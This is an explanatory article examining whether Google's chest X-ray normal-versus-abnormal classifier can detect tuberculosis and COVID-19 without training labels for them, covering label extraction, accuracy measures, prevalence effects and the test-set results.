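# Can a chest X-ray model detect diseases it was never trained on? The evidence and its limits

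## Chest X-rays, unseen diseases and how detectors are scored

A chest X-ray is a flat image of the lungs, heart and ribs, and doctors order more of them than any other kind of X-ray. In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021), Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues at Google put the worldwide number at about 837 million a year and noted a shortage of radiologists to read them. Deep-learning models, which learn to read images from many examples, could do some of this work. Most such models look for specific conditions, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and may miss others. The Google researchers trained a model only to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones. They reported that it also flagged tuberculosis (TB) and COVID-19, though as far as they knew its training images included neither disease. How far a clinic could rely on such a model depends first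 on what an X-ray can show.

### Findings and diseases

An X-ray machine sends X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Bone absorbs many of them and looks white, while air absorbs few and looks black, so healthy lungs look dark. Radiologists call the visible signs on an image findings. Bankier and colleagues (2024) define the usual ones in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. An opacity is any area that looks whiter than its surroundings. Consolidation is lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. An effusion is excess fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and chest wall. A cavity is a hole, usually left when dead tissue drains away. According to the glossary, neither "opacity" nor "consolidation" indicates a cause.

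One disease can produce several of these findings. *Imaging of thoracic tuberculosis* lists consolidation as one of the earliest signs of active TB, with cavities in up to half of patients as the disease progresses, and enlarged lymph nodes and effusions in people with weakened immune systems. The same finding can also have different causes. An effusion can come from infection, inflammation or cancer, and according to *Active pulmonary tuberculosis*, the consolidation of TB can be hard to tell from bacterial pneumonia when there is no cavity or enlarged node.

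COVID-19 was a new disease, but its findings on chest X-rays were already known from other diseases. *A study of the chest imaging findings of adult patients with COVID-19* examined 113 X-rays from patients admitted to a Johannesburg hospital. Hazy opacities appeared on 58% of them and consolidation on 29%, while cavities and pneumothorax appeared on none. A third of the X-rays were normal, which roughly limits the share of patients a detector could identify from the image alone, because a normal X-ray shows no sign of the disease that a radiologist could confirm.

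### From labelled images to a score

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the pixels of an image into a score. Its developers train it on images labelled 1 for abnormal or 0 for normal. For each image the classifier computes a score *p* between 0 and 1. A formula called the cross-entropy loss then measures the error as −log *p* if the image is abnormal and −log(1 − *p*) if it is normal. An abnormal X-ray that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the classifier gives each new X-ray a score. The procedure doesn't specify which features count as disease, so the classifier can learn to use any pattern in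 the pixels that lowers the loss.

An abnormality detector has one such output, for "contains something that needs follow-up", while a model trained on a list of diseases has one for each disease.

### Four situations called generalisation

A model generalises if it works on images unlike those it learned from. Researchers use "generalise" for at least four situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

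The most familiar kind of change is a move to a new hospital or scanner, where the diseases stay the same but the images look different. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, trace such differences to beam direction, image quality, the hospital's acquisition protocol and the patient group. For a model trained on adults, for instance, a child's chest X-ray is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the training data. *From Adults to Children* (2026) adds the period of data collection and warns that performance may drop considerably between datasets that address the same clinical problem.

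A new disease may also produce familiar findings, as COVID-19 did. A network trained on thousands of opacities can give a COVID-19 opacity a high score without having learned anything about the disease. Nabulsi and colleagues say they tested unseen diseases "rather than unseen CXR imaging features" (CXR means chest X-ray). They chose this because junior doctors recognise findings about as well as senior ones do, whereas accurate diagnosis depends heavily on experience. That is a fair reason, but it means the test can't establish whether a model would detect a disease with unfamiliar findings.

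A new kind of finding is a harder case. Suppose every abnormal training image had a white patch, and the next patient has a pneumothorax, which shows as a black region with a thin line at the edge of the lung. The score might be high because the image departs from normal, or low because it has no white patch. The training images don't determine which, so the only way to find out is to test the model on images of this kind.

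Finally, a finding may have been in the training images without a label of its own. The Google researchers removed every X-ray marked TB-positive and every one whose report mentioned TB, but they could not run laboratory tests on the whole collection, and they acknowledge that some TB cases may have remained. The network could have learned from such an image if it was labelled "abnormal" because of its consolidation. The training data cannot have included COVID-19, since the images date from 2010 to January 2018. Both diseases count as unseen because no training image was labelled with either, but only COVID-19 was certainly absent from the images themselves.

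Two terms from machine learning cover part of this ground. Covariate shift is a change in appearance. In the notation of *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), where *X* is the image, *Y* the label, *s* the source of the training data and *t* the target setting,

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X).$$

Covariate shift means that the mix of images changes, while the right answer for any given image stays the same. In semantic shift, test images belong to a class that the training labels did not include. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. It gives the example of a vision system that is shown a bicycle for the first time (semantic) or has to work at night (covariate).

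A change of scanner is covariate shift, but whether COVID-19 is semantic shift depends on the model's labels. COVID-19 is a new class for a model that sorts X-rays by disease, but not for an abnormality detector, because "abnormal" was already one of its labels. For the same reason, the pneumothorax in the example above is not a new class, even though the sign itself is new. A definition based on labels can therefore leave out the difference a radiologist would care about most.

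The two shifts also tend to occur together. The Google model was trained on images from hospitals in five Indian cities and tested on COVID-19 images from Illinois, so both the hospital and the disease were new. Researchers can hold some imaging conditions constant. To compare four public collections from the United States and Spain, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept only images taken with the beam passing from back to front, because the view alone is a well-documented source of shift.

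### Measures of accuracy

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the test or expert reading that they take as the truth. The choice of standard can change the score a good deal. If the standard is a COVID-19 swab and the model flags the X-ray of a patient with a negative swab and a large effusion, the flag counts as a false alarm even though the X-ray is abnormal.

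Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out the four basic measures. Each is a fraction of patients:

- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the test flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
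- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that are truly negative: true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives).

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right in patients already known to have, or not have, the condition. A doctor with a result in hand needs the predictive values, which give the probability that a positive or negative result is correct.

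All four depend on the operating point, the score above which the model calls an X-ray abnormal. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer. At a cut-off of 0.05, its sensitivity was 99.6% and its specificity 3%. At 0.15, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 57%.

Human readers of X-rays face a similar trade-off when they decide what to look for. The World Health Organization's *5.2.3 Chest X-ray* allows TB screening programmes to count as positive either any abnormality or only one suggestive of TB. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found a pooled sensitivity of about 95% and specificity of about 89% for any abnormality, compared with about 85% and 96% for the narrower reading. Most of these figures rest on evidence of low or very low certainty,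 but a broader criterion would be expected to raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two abnormal X-rays score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The abnormal X-ray scores higher in three of the four possible abnormal-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The measure is useful for comparing models or hospitals. *CARL-CXR* (2026), for example, cites earlier work in which models trained on one of two large American collections, from Boston and Stanford, had an AUC 0.05 to 0.15 lower on the other, depending on the finding. But the AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients. It doesn't show where to put the threshold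 or how many of the patients the model clears will be sick.

### One model in two clinics

Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 40% specificity, and two sites each use it on 1,000 patients. At one site, 20% of the patients have an abnormal X-ray. At the other, perhaps a hospital ward during an outbreak, 60% do.

| | 20% abnormal | 60% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged correctly | 190 | 570 |
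| Missed | 10 | 30 |
| Normal X-rays | 800 | 400 |
| Cleared correctly | 320 | 160 |
| False alarms | 480 | 240 |
| PPV | 190 / 670 = 28% | 570 / 810 = 70% |
| NPV | 320 / 330 = 97% | 160 / 190 = 84% |

The same model gives different reassurance in different clinics. Of the patients it clears, about 1 in 33 has an abnormal X-ray in the first clinic and about 1 in 6 in the second, though neither the software nor the threshold has changed. The general formula is

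$$\text{NPV} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) \times \text{prevalence} + \text{specificity} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}.$$

A high NPV can therefore result more from a low share of abnormal X-rays at the clinic than from the model's accuracy. In the first clinic, someone who declared every X-ray normal without looking would be right 80% of the time.

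The Google model's results on general abnormalities follow the pattern. At its high-sensitivity threshold, NPV was 0.98 on an Indian test set in which 24% of X-rays were abnormal, and 0.85 on an American set in which 71% were. AUC was higher on the American set (0.94, against 0.87 on the Indian set), so the model ranked patients better there even though its negative results were less reliable. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each set, which makes the comparison slightly less direct. Still, the difference in prevalence is enough to account for the gap in NPV. Putting the American set's sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.71) into the formula with a prevalence of 24% gives an NPV of 0.98, the same as on the Indian set.

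The two-clinic example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which Monaghan and colleagues regard as reasonable for most purposes. However, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity, where it varied with prevalence, fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. If these figures are percentage points, then at the top of that range the second clinic's specificity would be 20% instead of 40%, and its NPV would be about 73% instead of 84%.

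Thresholds also transfer poorly between settings. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence between development and use can make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable and accuracy figures from the development data misleading. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises hospitals to test a model on their own patients and treats PPV and NPV at the local prevalence as more relevant to radiologists than AUC. This advice is hard to follow for a new disease, because a clinic has few confirmed cases to test on and no reliable prevalence from which to calculate PPV and NPV.

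## How the Google model learned to separate normal from abnormal

A developer normally needs labelled images of a disease to train a model to identify it, and nobody has those when the disease is new. Nabulsi and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling X-rays only as normal or abnormal. A hospital archive already holds enough X-rays and written reports to supply hundreds of thousands of such labels.

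### The training images

The X-rays used in *Detecting Abnormal Chest X-rays using Deep Learning* (Nabulsi and Chen, 2021) came from Apollo Hospitals in Bangalore, Bhubaneswar, Chennai, Hyderabad and New Delhi, India. The collection held 1,052,274 images from 794,501 patients. They came from consecutive inpatient and outpatient visits, so common conditions appeared more often than rare ones. Google had already used this archive to develop models for four specific findings, including pneumothorax and opacity, in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019).

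The researchers randomly split the collection into training, tuning and test sets, keeping each patient's X-rays in the same set. Otherwise the network could do well on the test by recognising a chest it had already seen. After exclusions, the training set held 250,066 X-rays from 213,889 patients. About a fifth of these X-rays were front-to-back images, the usual view for inpatients. The tuning set, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate, had no front-to-back images.

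The researchers didn't need to filter out COVID-19, because the images predate it. They excluded images that had a TB label or a report mentioning TB, including reports in which a radiologist considered TB and ruled it out. But if a radiologist missed TB and filed a standard normal report, the image would have stayed in the data, labeled normal. Nabulsi and colleagues don't estimate how many TB cases remained.

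### Labels from radiology reports

The researchers labeled the training images by running simple text searches on the reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care, without having anyone re-read the images.

Radiologists often file a stock report for a normal X-ray. The researchers collected the report texts that appeared at least 50 times, checked by hand that each described a normal scan, and labelled as normal every X-ray whose report used one of those texts. In a preprint of the study, Nabulsi and colleagues list the five most common texts. Four of them differ only in headings and punctuation, and together they account for 130,446 X-rays, about 77% of the 169,127 normal images in the training set.

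The researchers labeled an X-ray abnormal if its report lacked a phrase that marks a normal scan. They searched for "normal study" and for "no significant abnormality" in the impression, the report's closing summary. This gave 80,939 abnormal images, or 32% of the training set. It isn't clear how they combined the two searches. Only 39,628 reports lacked the first phrase, so fewer than half of the abnormal images can have come from reports that lacked both. Perhaps the researchers applied the two searches to reports from different hospitals.

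The two rules leave some X-rays unlabeled. Suppose a radiologist describes a chest in her own words and concludes "normal study". Her report matches no stock text, so the X-ray doesn't count as normal. But the report contains the key phrase, so the X-ray doesn't count as abnormal either. According to the published description, it would have been left out of training. The network therefore learned mostly from X-rays unremarkable enough for a stock report and from X-rays that no radiologist had summed up as normal. The training data probably included few borderline images, which are the ones a clinic would most want help with.

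The study's definition of abnormal also excludes some visible problems, such as old fractures and degenerative changes, because nobody needs to act on them. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) made a similar choice for healed rib fractures and for devices such as pacemakers. Radiologists could apply this definition to each image when they labelled Google's test sets, but the text searches could not. A report that mentions an old fracture is not a stock normal report, so the X-ray would either count as abnormal or be excluded, depending on how the radiologist summed it up. The network therefore probably saw few old fractures labelled normal, and this mismatch with the test labels may cause some of its false alarms.

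Evidence on the accuracy of labels taken from reports is mixed, even within one collection. ChestX-ray14 is a public set of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with labels that software extracted from the reports. Tang and colleagues found that these labels agreed with the majority view of three radiologists on 97% of 1,344 images, which they had selected to balance normal and abnormal. Google had three radiologists re-read 810 images from the same collection. The radiologists saw an effusion in 226 images, 55 of which had the public label "no finding".

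### From pixels to a score

The Google model is a convolutional neural network. It slides a small grid of weights across the image, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. A grid with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right, for example, gives large values at vertical edges. Later layers apply the same operation to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as the curve of a rib or the blurred border of an opacity.

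An X-ray passes through four steps:

1. The software shrinks the image to 600 × 600 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the original.
2. It rescales the pixel values of each image to run from 0 to 1, which removes some of the differences in brightness between scanners.
3. It copies the grey image into three identical layers, because the network expects the red, green and blue layers of a colour photograph.
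4. The network, a design called EfficientNet-B7, turns these layers into one score between 0 and 1.

Some of the originals were more than 4,000 pixels wide, so the first step discards a lot of detail. This seems to have little effect on performance. Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels gave slightly lower results, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues also found no significant difference between images 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide.

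The network takes colour images as input because its starting weights came from a copy already trained to classify everyday photographs, a procedure called pretraining. The published paper names ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the preprint refers to 300 million natural images. Having learned to detect edges and textures in photographs helps the network learn from X-rays, at least when there are few X-rays to train on. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining helped with about 8,500 training images. They also cite work by Dunnmon and colleagues in which it raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.94 with 18,000 images but made no significant difference with 180,000. Google's training set was larger still, and Nabulsi and colleagues say only that starting from ImageNet "appeared to improve results".

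The Google researchers chose EfficientNet-B7 because it did better than other networks on the tuning set. The choice probably mattered little. *CheXtransfer* (2021) compared networks on ImageNet and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and found no relationship between how well they did on each. The rank correlation was 0.06 with pretraining and 0.08 without.

Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the measure of error described earlier. At each step the training program computes the gradient *g*, the direction in which a small change in the weights *w* would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The researchers used a variant called momentum, which keeps a running total *v* of past gradients. In its usual form, with their settings, the update is

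$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - 0.0004\,v.$$

If successive gradients point in the same direction, *v* grows to ten times the size of one gradient. If they keep changing sign, they largely cancel. The weights therefore move quickly in consistent directions and slowly in noisy ones.

A network with this many weights can memorise its training images, so the researchers used two common techniques to prevent this. Dropout sets a random half of the values in a layer to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Augmentation alters the images at random but keeps their labels the same. The program flipped X-rays left to right, padded and cropped them, and changed their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, though changes to saturation and hue should have no effect on a grey image.

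Every augmentation is based on an assumption about which differences between images don't matter. Cropping and changes in brightness resemble real differences in positioning and exposure, so they seem safe. Flipping is more questionable, because the chest isn't symmetrical. A flipped normal X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side but is still labeled normal, so training pushed the network to ignore which side the heart is on. If a patient's organs were mirrored and nothing else was wrong, the network would probably not give the X-ray a high abnormality score.

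The score doesn't identify the finding or its location. For a few examples, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image most influenced the score, and drew outlines around those regions. They caution that the outlines may not match the true borders of an abnormality.

### Results on general abnormalities

The researchers tested the model on 7,747 X-rays from the same Indian hospitals, from patients outside the training set, and on the 810 American images from ChestX-ray14. Three US radiologists read each image, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

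It may seem odd that the model did better on images from another country, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.87 on the Indian set. The likely reason is the mix of cases. The American set had 136 pneumothoraces among 810 images, while the Indian set had 2 among 7,747. The preprint gives results by finding, with each AUC comparing images that show the finding against normal images:

| Finding | Indian set: images | AUC | American set: images | AUC |
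|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 213 | 0.99 | 226 | 0.99 |
| Pneumothorax | 2 | 1.00 | 136 | 0.98 |
| Enlarged heart | 724 | 0.93 | 81 | 0.96 |
| Lung mass | 29 | 0.96 | 99 | 0.97 |
| Lung nodule | 188 | 0.82 | 130 | 0.94 |
| Other | 377 | 0.79 | 58 | 0.78 |

Effusions were easy to detect in both countries. Nodules, which are small, were much harder to detect in the Indian set. The lowest figures are for "other", which covers findings outside the researchers' list and, in the American set at least, cases where the radiologists could not agree on what they saw.

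Two more radiologists, with 2 and 13 years of experience, read both test sets without information about the patients. On the Indian set, their sensitivity was 48% and 54% and their specificity was 95% and 94%. At its high-specificity threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 91%, so it found more abnormal images but also raised more false alarms. The radiologists did much better on the American set, with sensitivity of 87% and 81% and specificity of 89% and 94%. On that set, the model had 95% sensitivity and 71% specificity at one threshold, and 16% sensitivity and 100% specificity at the other. Neither result is close enough to the radiologists' figures for a direct comparison.

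These radiologists' sensitivity of about 50% was measured against the vote of other radiologists, and whether a finding needs follow-up is partly a matter of judgement. It therefore doesn't mean that they missed half of all serious disease. The two readers called 15% and 18% of the Indian images abnormal, compared with 24% for the panel. The model's scores also tended to rise with the number of panel members who had called an image abnormal, so some of the shortfall in its AUC probably reflects disagreement among experts about what counts as abnormal.

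At its high-sensitivity threshold, the model caught 98% of the abnormal images in the Indian set, but it flagged 70% of all images, and only a third of those flags were correct. This threshold is more useful for setting aside normal X-rays than for finding disease. The researchers simulated a clinic in which radiologists read only the flagged images. The radiologists had 30% fewer images to read on the Indian set and 24% fewer on the American one, while their sensitivity fell by about half a percentage point and one percentage point, respectively. The drop was small partly because the radiologists, reading without the model, had also missed most of the abnormal images it missed.

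### Earlier classifiers

Other groups had already trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) developed one in South Korea with 54,221 normal and 35,613 abnormal images. The abnormal images covered only four diseases: lung cancer, active TB, pneumonia and pneumothorax. Radiologists checked every image and removed 3,260 supposedly normal X-rays that showed a significant abnormality and 5,527 supposedly abnormal ones that looked normal to them.

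On five test sets from Korea and France, this classifier had a median AUC of 0.979. That is well above Google's 0.87 on the Indian set, but the Korean classifier had an easier task because every abnormal image in its tests showed one of the four diseases from training. Google's Indian set included whatever abnormalities appeared in a random sample of patients. Hwang and colleagues defended their short list by arguing that training on every thoracic disease, including rare or clinically irrelevant abnormalities, could cause many false positives. The Google model did flag 62% of the normal images in the Indian set at its high-sensitivity threshold. However, using a short list did not reliably prevent false positives, since the Korean classifier flagged 43% of normal images in the French test set at its own high-sensitivity threshold.

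Tang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.98 on images from the institution that had supplied their training data and 0.94 on images from Indiana. They point out that an earlier classifier by Yates and colleagues, which also had an AUC of 0.98, used normal X-rays from one hospital network and abnormal ones from another institution, so it could have scored well by telling the two sources apart. By 2019 companies were selling such software. In *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads*, Ridley reports that a commercial algorithm had an AUC of 0.95 on more than 1,000 X-rays from a Seoul emergency department. Google's study added tests on two diseases that its training labels did not include.

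### Why the design could carry over to new diseases

The usual explanation is that the abnormal class is broad. Its 80,939 images cover many conditions, including many rare ones, and all carry the same label. A network that learned to recognise only pneumonia would still have a high loss on effusions, masses and enlarged hearts, so it has to respond to many kinds of finding to reduce the loss. A disease absent from the training images should then get a high score if it produces one of those findings.

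Hwang and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Their classifier correctly identified 95% of pneumothoraces but only 21% of TB cases when choosing which of its four diseases an abnormal X-ray showed. It often confused TB, pneumonia and cancer, which the researchers attributed to overlapping findings. Yet at the high-sensitivity threshold it flagged at least 83% of cases of each disease in every test set. A network can evidently detect that a TB patient's lungs are abnormal without being able to identify TB. Nabulsi and Chen add that the Google model was a useful starting point for training a dedicated TB detector, so the features it had learned were probably relevant to TB.

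The results for "other" findings suggest a limit. Nabulsi and colleagues note that the model outperformed the radiologists on this group, and they take this as a sign that it may be robust to uncommon findings. At the high-sensitivity threshold, the model caught 95% of these images in the Indian set, while the radiologists caught 31% and 29%, but at that threshold it also flagged 62% of normal images. At the high-specificity threshold, the preprint's percentages imply that the model caught roughly a third of them, close to the radiologists' result. The researchers' list did not include these findings, but nobody had removed them from the training images.

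The study didn't test the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by training the same network twice, once with the full abnormal class and once with only a few diseases in it, and comparing the two versions on a disease that neither had seen. They could also remove every effusion from the training set and check whether the network still flagged effusions. The explanation predicts a high AUC on TB, and the model achieved one (0.95 and 0.97 on two test sets), but unrecorded TB cases in the training images could also have contributed to that result.

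## What the tests on tuberculosis and COVID-19 measured

Nabulsi and colleagues tested the model on unseen diseases with four sets of X-rays, two for TB and two for COVID-19. The AUCs were 0.95 and 0.97 for TB, but only 0.68 and 0.65 for COVID-19. Most of that gap seems to come from differences between the patients in the test sets rather than from the model.

### The four test sets

| Test set | X-rays | With the disease | Reference standard | AUC for the disease | AUC for any abnormality |
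|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, China | 462 | 241 (52%) with TB | Radiologists' readings without clinical tests | 0.95 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Montgomery County, US | 133 | 53 (40%) with TB | Radiology reports confirmed by clinical tests | 0.97 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Chicago, first hospital | 1,819 | 583 (32%) with COVID-19 | PCR test | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Chicago, second hospital | 605 | 290 (48%) with COVID-19 | PCR test | 0.65 | 0.86 |

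For TB, the researchers give the last figure only as a range across the two sets.

*Two public chest X-ray datasets for computer-aided screening of pulmonary diseases* (Jaeger, Candemir and colleagues, 2014) describes where both TB sets came from. The Shenzhen images come from a hospital's outpatient clinics, mostly in September 2012, and the Montgomery images come from a county TB screening programme in Maryland. Each site used one type of X-ray machine for both sick and healthy patients, so a difference between scanners can't explain the high AUCs.

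The Google paper is inconsistent about which TB set is which. Its table of test sets lists the larger one, TB-1, as Shenzhen and the smaller one, TB-2, as Montgomery, but its description of the labels has them the other way round. Only Montgomery's radiology reports were checked against clinical tests and patient history, so a reader can't tell from the paper alone which AUC was measured against the stronger standard. Jaeger and colleagues report that the Shenzhen collection has 662 images, 336 of them with TB. The Google researchers used 200 images from TB-1, 95 of them with TB, to choose thresholds, and tested the model on the other 462, of which 241 had TB. Those numbers add up to the Shenzhen totals, so TB-1 must be Shenzhen, and the larger set is the one without clinical confirmation. In the preprint, Nabulsi and colleagues had described the TB cases in both sets as microbiologically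 confirmed, but they dropped that statement from the published version.

The COVID-19 images come from patients who visited two Chicago hospitals in March 2020. The researchers kept only each patient's first X-ray of the visit, and only for patients who had a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material. They counted a patient as positive after one positive test. Because PCR misses 20% or more of infections in people with symptoms, they counted a patient as negative only if the patient had at least two negative tests 12 hours apart and no positive one.

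That rule makes the negative labels more reliable, but it probably also changes who the negative patients are. A doctor is more likely to repeat a negative test if the patient still appears to have COVID-19, so many patients in the comparison group must have been ill with something else.

### Tuberculosis

The comparison group in the TB sets was much healthier. Jaeger and colleagues describe every image without TB as normal and every image with TB as showing signs of it. The file names end in 0 for a normal X-ray and 1 for an abnormal one. *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* describes the Shenzhen set in the same way. Nabulsi and colleagues caution that an X-ray without TB could still show another abnormality, but their data suggest that few did. They had another radiologist label each image normal or abnormal, and these readers called only about 5% of the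 TB-negative images abnormal.

The model's task was therefore very close to the one it was built for. It had to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and TB was the only common abnormality. It did this well on X-rays from two countries that were not represented in its training data. At the high-specificity threshold, it caught 81% of TB cases in Shenzhen and 91% in Montgomery, with specificity of 95% and 94%. The radiologists had almost the same specificity (95% and 96%) but caught fewer cases (70% and 79%). Because the specificities are so close, this comparison is fairer than most in the study.

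The researchers also used the 200 Shenzhen images to choose a high-sensitivity threshold, aiming for 95% sensitivity. In the Shenzhen test set, sensitivity was 90%, or about 23 missed cases out of 241. In Montgomery, the model missed one case out of 53 but flagged 30 of the 80 normal X-rays, a false-alarm rate of 38% compared with 20% in Shenzhen. Normal X-rays from Montgomery tended to get higher scores than those from Shenzhen. One of the study's example false alarms was a normal X-ray stored with black and white reversed, which was not corrected before the model received it. An odd-looking image of healthy lungs can evidently get a high score, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

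The Shenzhen labels came from radiologists looking at X-rays, the same evidence the model uses, and no choice of threshold can fix that problem. A patient with TB whose lungs looked clear would have been labelled normal, and the model's answer would have counted as correct if it also called them normal. The AUC of 0.95 therefore measures how well the model agrees with radiologists about which X-rays look like TB. Montgomery's clinical tests guard against the opposite error, labelling a patient with TB who didn't have it. But the Montgomery TB cases also all had visible signs on their X-rays, so neither set can show how many people with TB the model would miss.

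A later Google study gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024) tested an updated version of the abnormality detector and a model trained specifically to detect TB at three health facilities in Lusaka, Zambia. The participants were adults who had TB symptoms, lived with a TB patient or had just been diagnosed with HIV. The reference standard for TB was laboratory testing of sputum, the material coughed up from the lungs.

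Against that standard, the dedicated TB model had an AUC of 0.87, lower than the 2021 abnormality detector's 0.95 and 0.97. The gap probably reflects the harder Zambian test rather than a disadvantage of training on TB. Some people with TB had X-rays that looked normal apart from mild scarring, and many people without TB had other abnormalities. In total, 554 participants had an abnormal X-ray, but only 192 had confirmed TB. The TB model's AUC was 0.83 in people with HIV, in whom TB often looks unusual or doesn't show on an X-ray, and 0.76 in people who had had TB before. Ten radiologists also found the test difficult, with an average sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 82%.

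The abnormality detector was very good at identifying abnormal X-rays in Zambia, with an AUC of 0.97 against the majority view of three radiologists. At the high-sensitivity threshold, which the researchers had fixed in advance using a pilot of 493 local patients, it had 97% sensitivity and 79% specificity. This is good evidence that the design works in a new country and on patients enrolled as they arrived. But Kazemzadeh and colleagues scored the detector on abnormality, not TB status, so they didn't repeat the unseen-disease test.

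### Why the COVID-19 scores were so low

On the Chicago images, the same score has an AUC of 0.68 or 0.65 for detecting COVID-19 and 0.86 for detecting any abnormality. The model therefore still recognised abnormal lungs almost as well as on the Indian test set, where the AUC was 0.87, even though every Chicago image was a front-to-back view and every Indian test image was the easier back-to-front kind.

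The figures are low because "abnormal" and "has COVID-19" are different categories. One of four radiologists read each Chicago X-ray without information about the patient and marked it normal or abnormal. At the first hospital, the radiologists called 55% of the COVID-19 patients abnormal and 75% of the others normal, so as a test for COVID-19 their readings had a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.75.

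Now imagine a detector that reproduces those readings perfectly and gives only a yes or a no. To find its AUC for COVID-19, take one random patient with the disease and one without. The detector ranks them correctly if it flags only the first. If it flags both or neither, the result is a tie, which counts as half. This gives

$$\text{AUC} = 0.55 \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.55 \times 0.25 + 0.45 \times 0.75) = 0.65,$$

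which is also the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.55 + 0.75) / 2. At the second hospital, where the rates were 0.53 and 0.68, the same formula gives about 0.61. A detector that never disagreed with the radiologists about what is abnormal would therefore have scored slightly lower on COVID-19 than the Google model did. That doesn't mean the model beat the radiologists, because an AUC calculated from a yes or no throws away any sense of how abnormal an X-ray looks. It does mean that a figure of 0.65 is no sign of a failure to detect abnormalities.

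The researchers give two reasons for the low AUCs. Many patients without COVID-19 had other chest problems, and many patients with COVID-19 had normal X-rays. In their blog post, Nabulsi and Chen mention only the first, but the second seems to matter more. The perfect detector falls short of an AUC of 1 by 0.35, of which 0.225 comes from the 45% of COVID-19 patients whose X-rays looked normal and 0.125 from the 25% of other patients whose X-rays looked abnormal. Making the comparison group as healthy as the one in the TB sets would raise the AUC to about 0.75, far below the TB results.

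The reference standard for "any abnormality" was probably weaker here than in the general test sets, where three radiologists voted. Nabulsi and colleagues report that 24.9% of the COVID-negative patients at the first hospital and 31.5% at the second had other findings. These percentages almost exactly match the shares of negative patients that the single readers called abnormal, which suggests that both sets of figures come from the same readings. If so, the AUC of 0.86 measures agreement with one radiologist per image.

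The published figures also allow a rough check of whether the score carried any information about COVID-19 beyond "abnormal". Suppose it carried none. If each patient with COVID-19 at the first hospital were paired at random with a patient without it, only the COVID-19 patient's X-ray would look abnormal in 41% of pairs, and the model would rank that patient higher in 86% of those. Only the other patient's X-ray would look abnormal in 11% of pairs, and the model would rank the COVID-19 patient higher in 14% of those. In the remaining pairs, it would rank the COVID-19 patient higher half the time. This predicts an AUC of 0.61, but the model reached 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.71). At the second hospital, the predicted AUC is 0.58 and the model reached 0.65.

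The study doesn't show what in the images caused the difference. COVID-19 opacities may have been more extensive than the findings in other patients, or the network may have responded to faint signs in X-rays that the radiologists called normal. It could also have responded to something unrelated to the lungs, such as how staff positioned the sicker patients.

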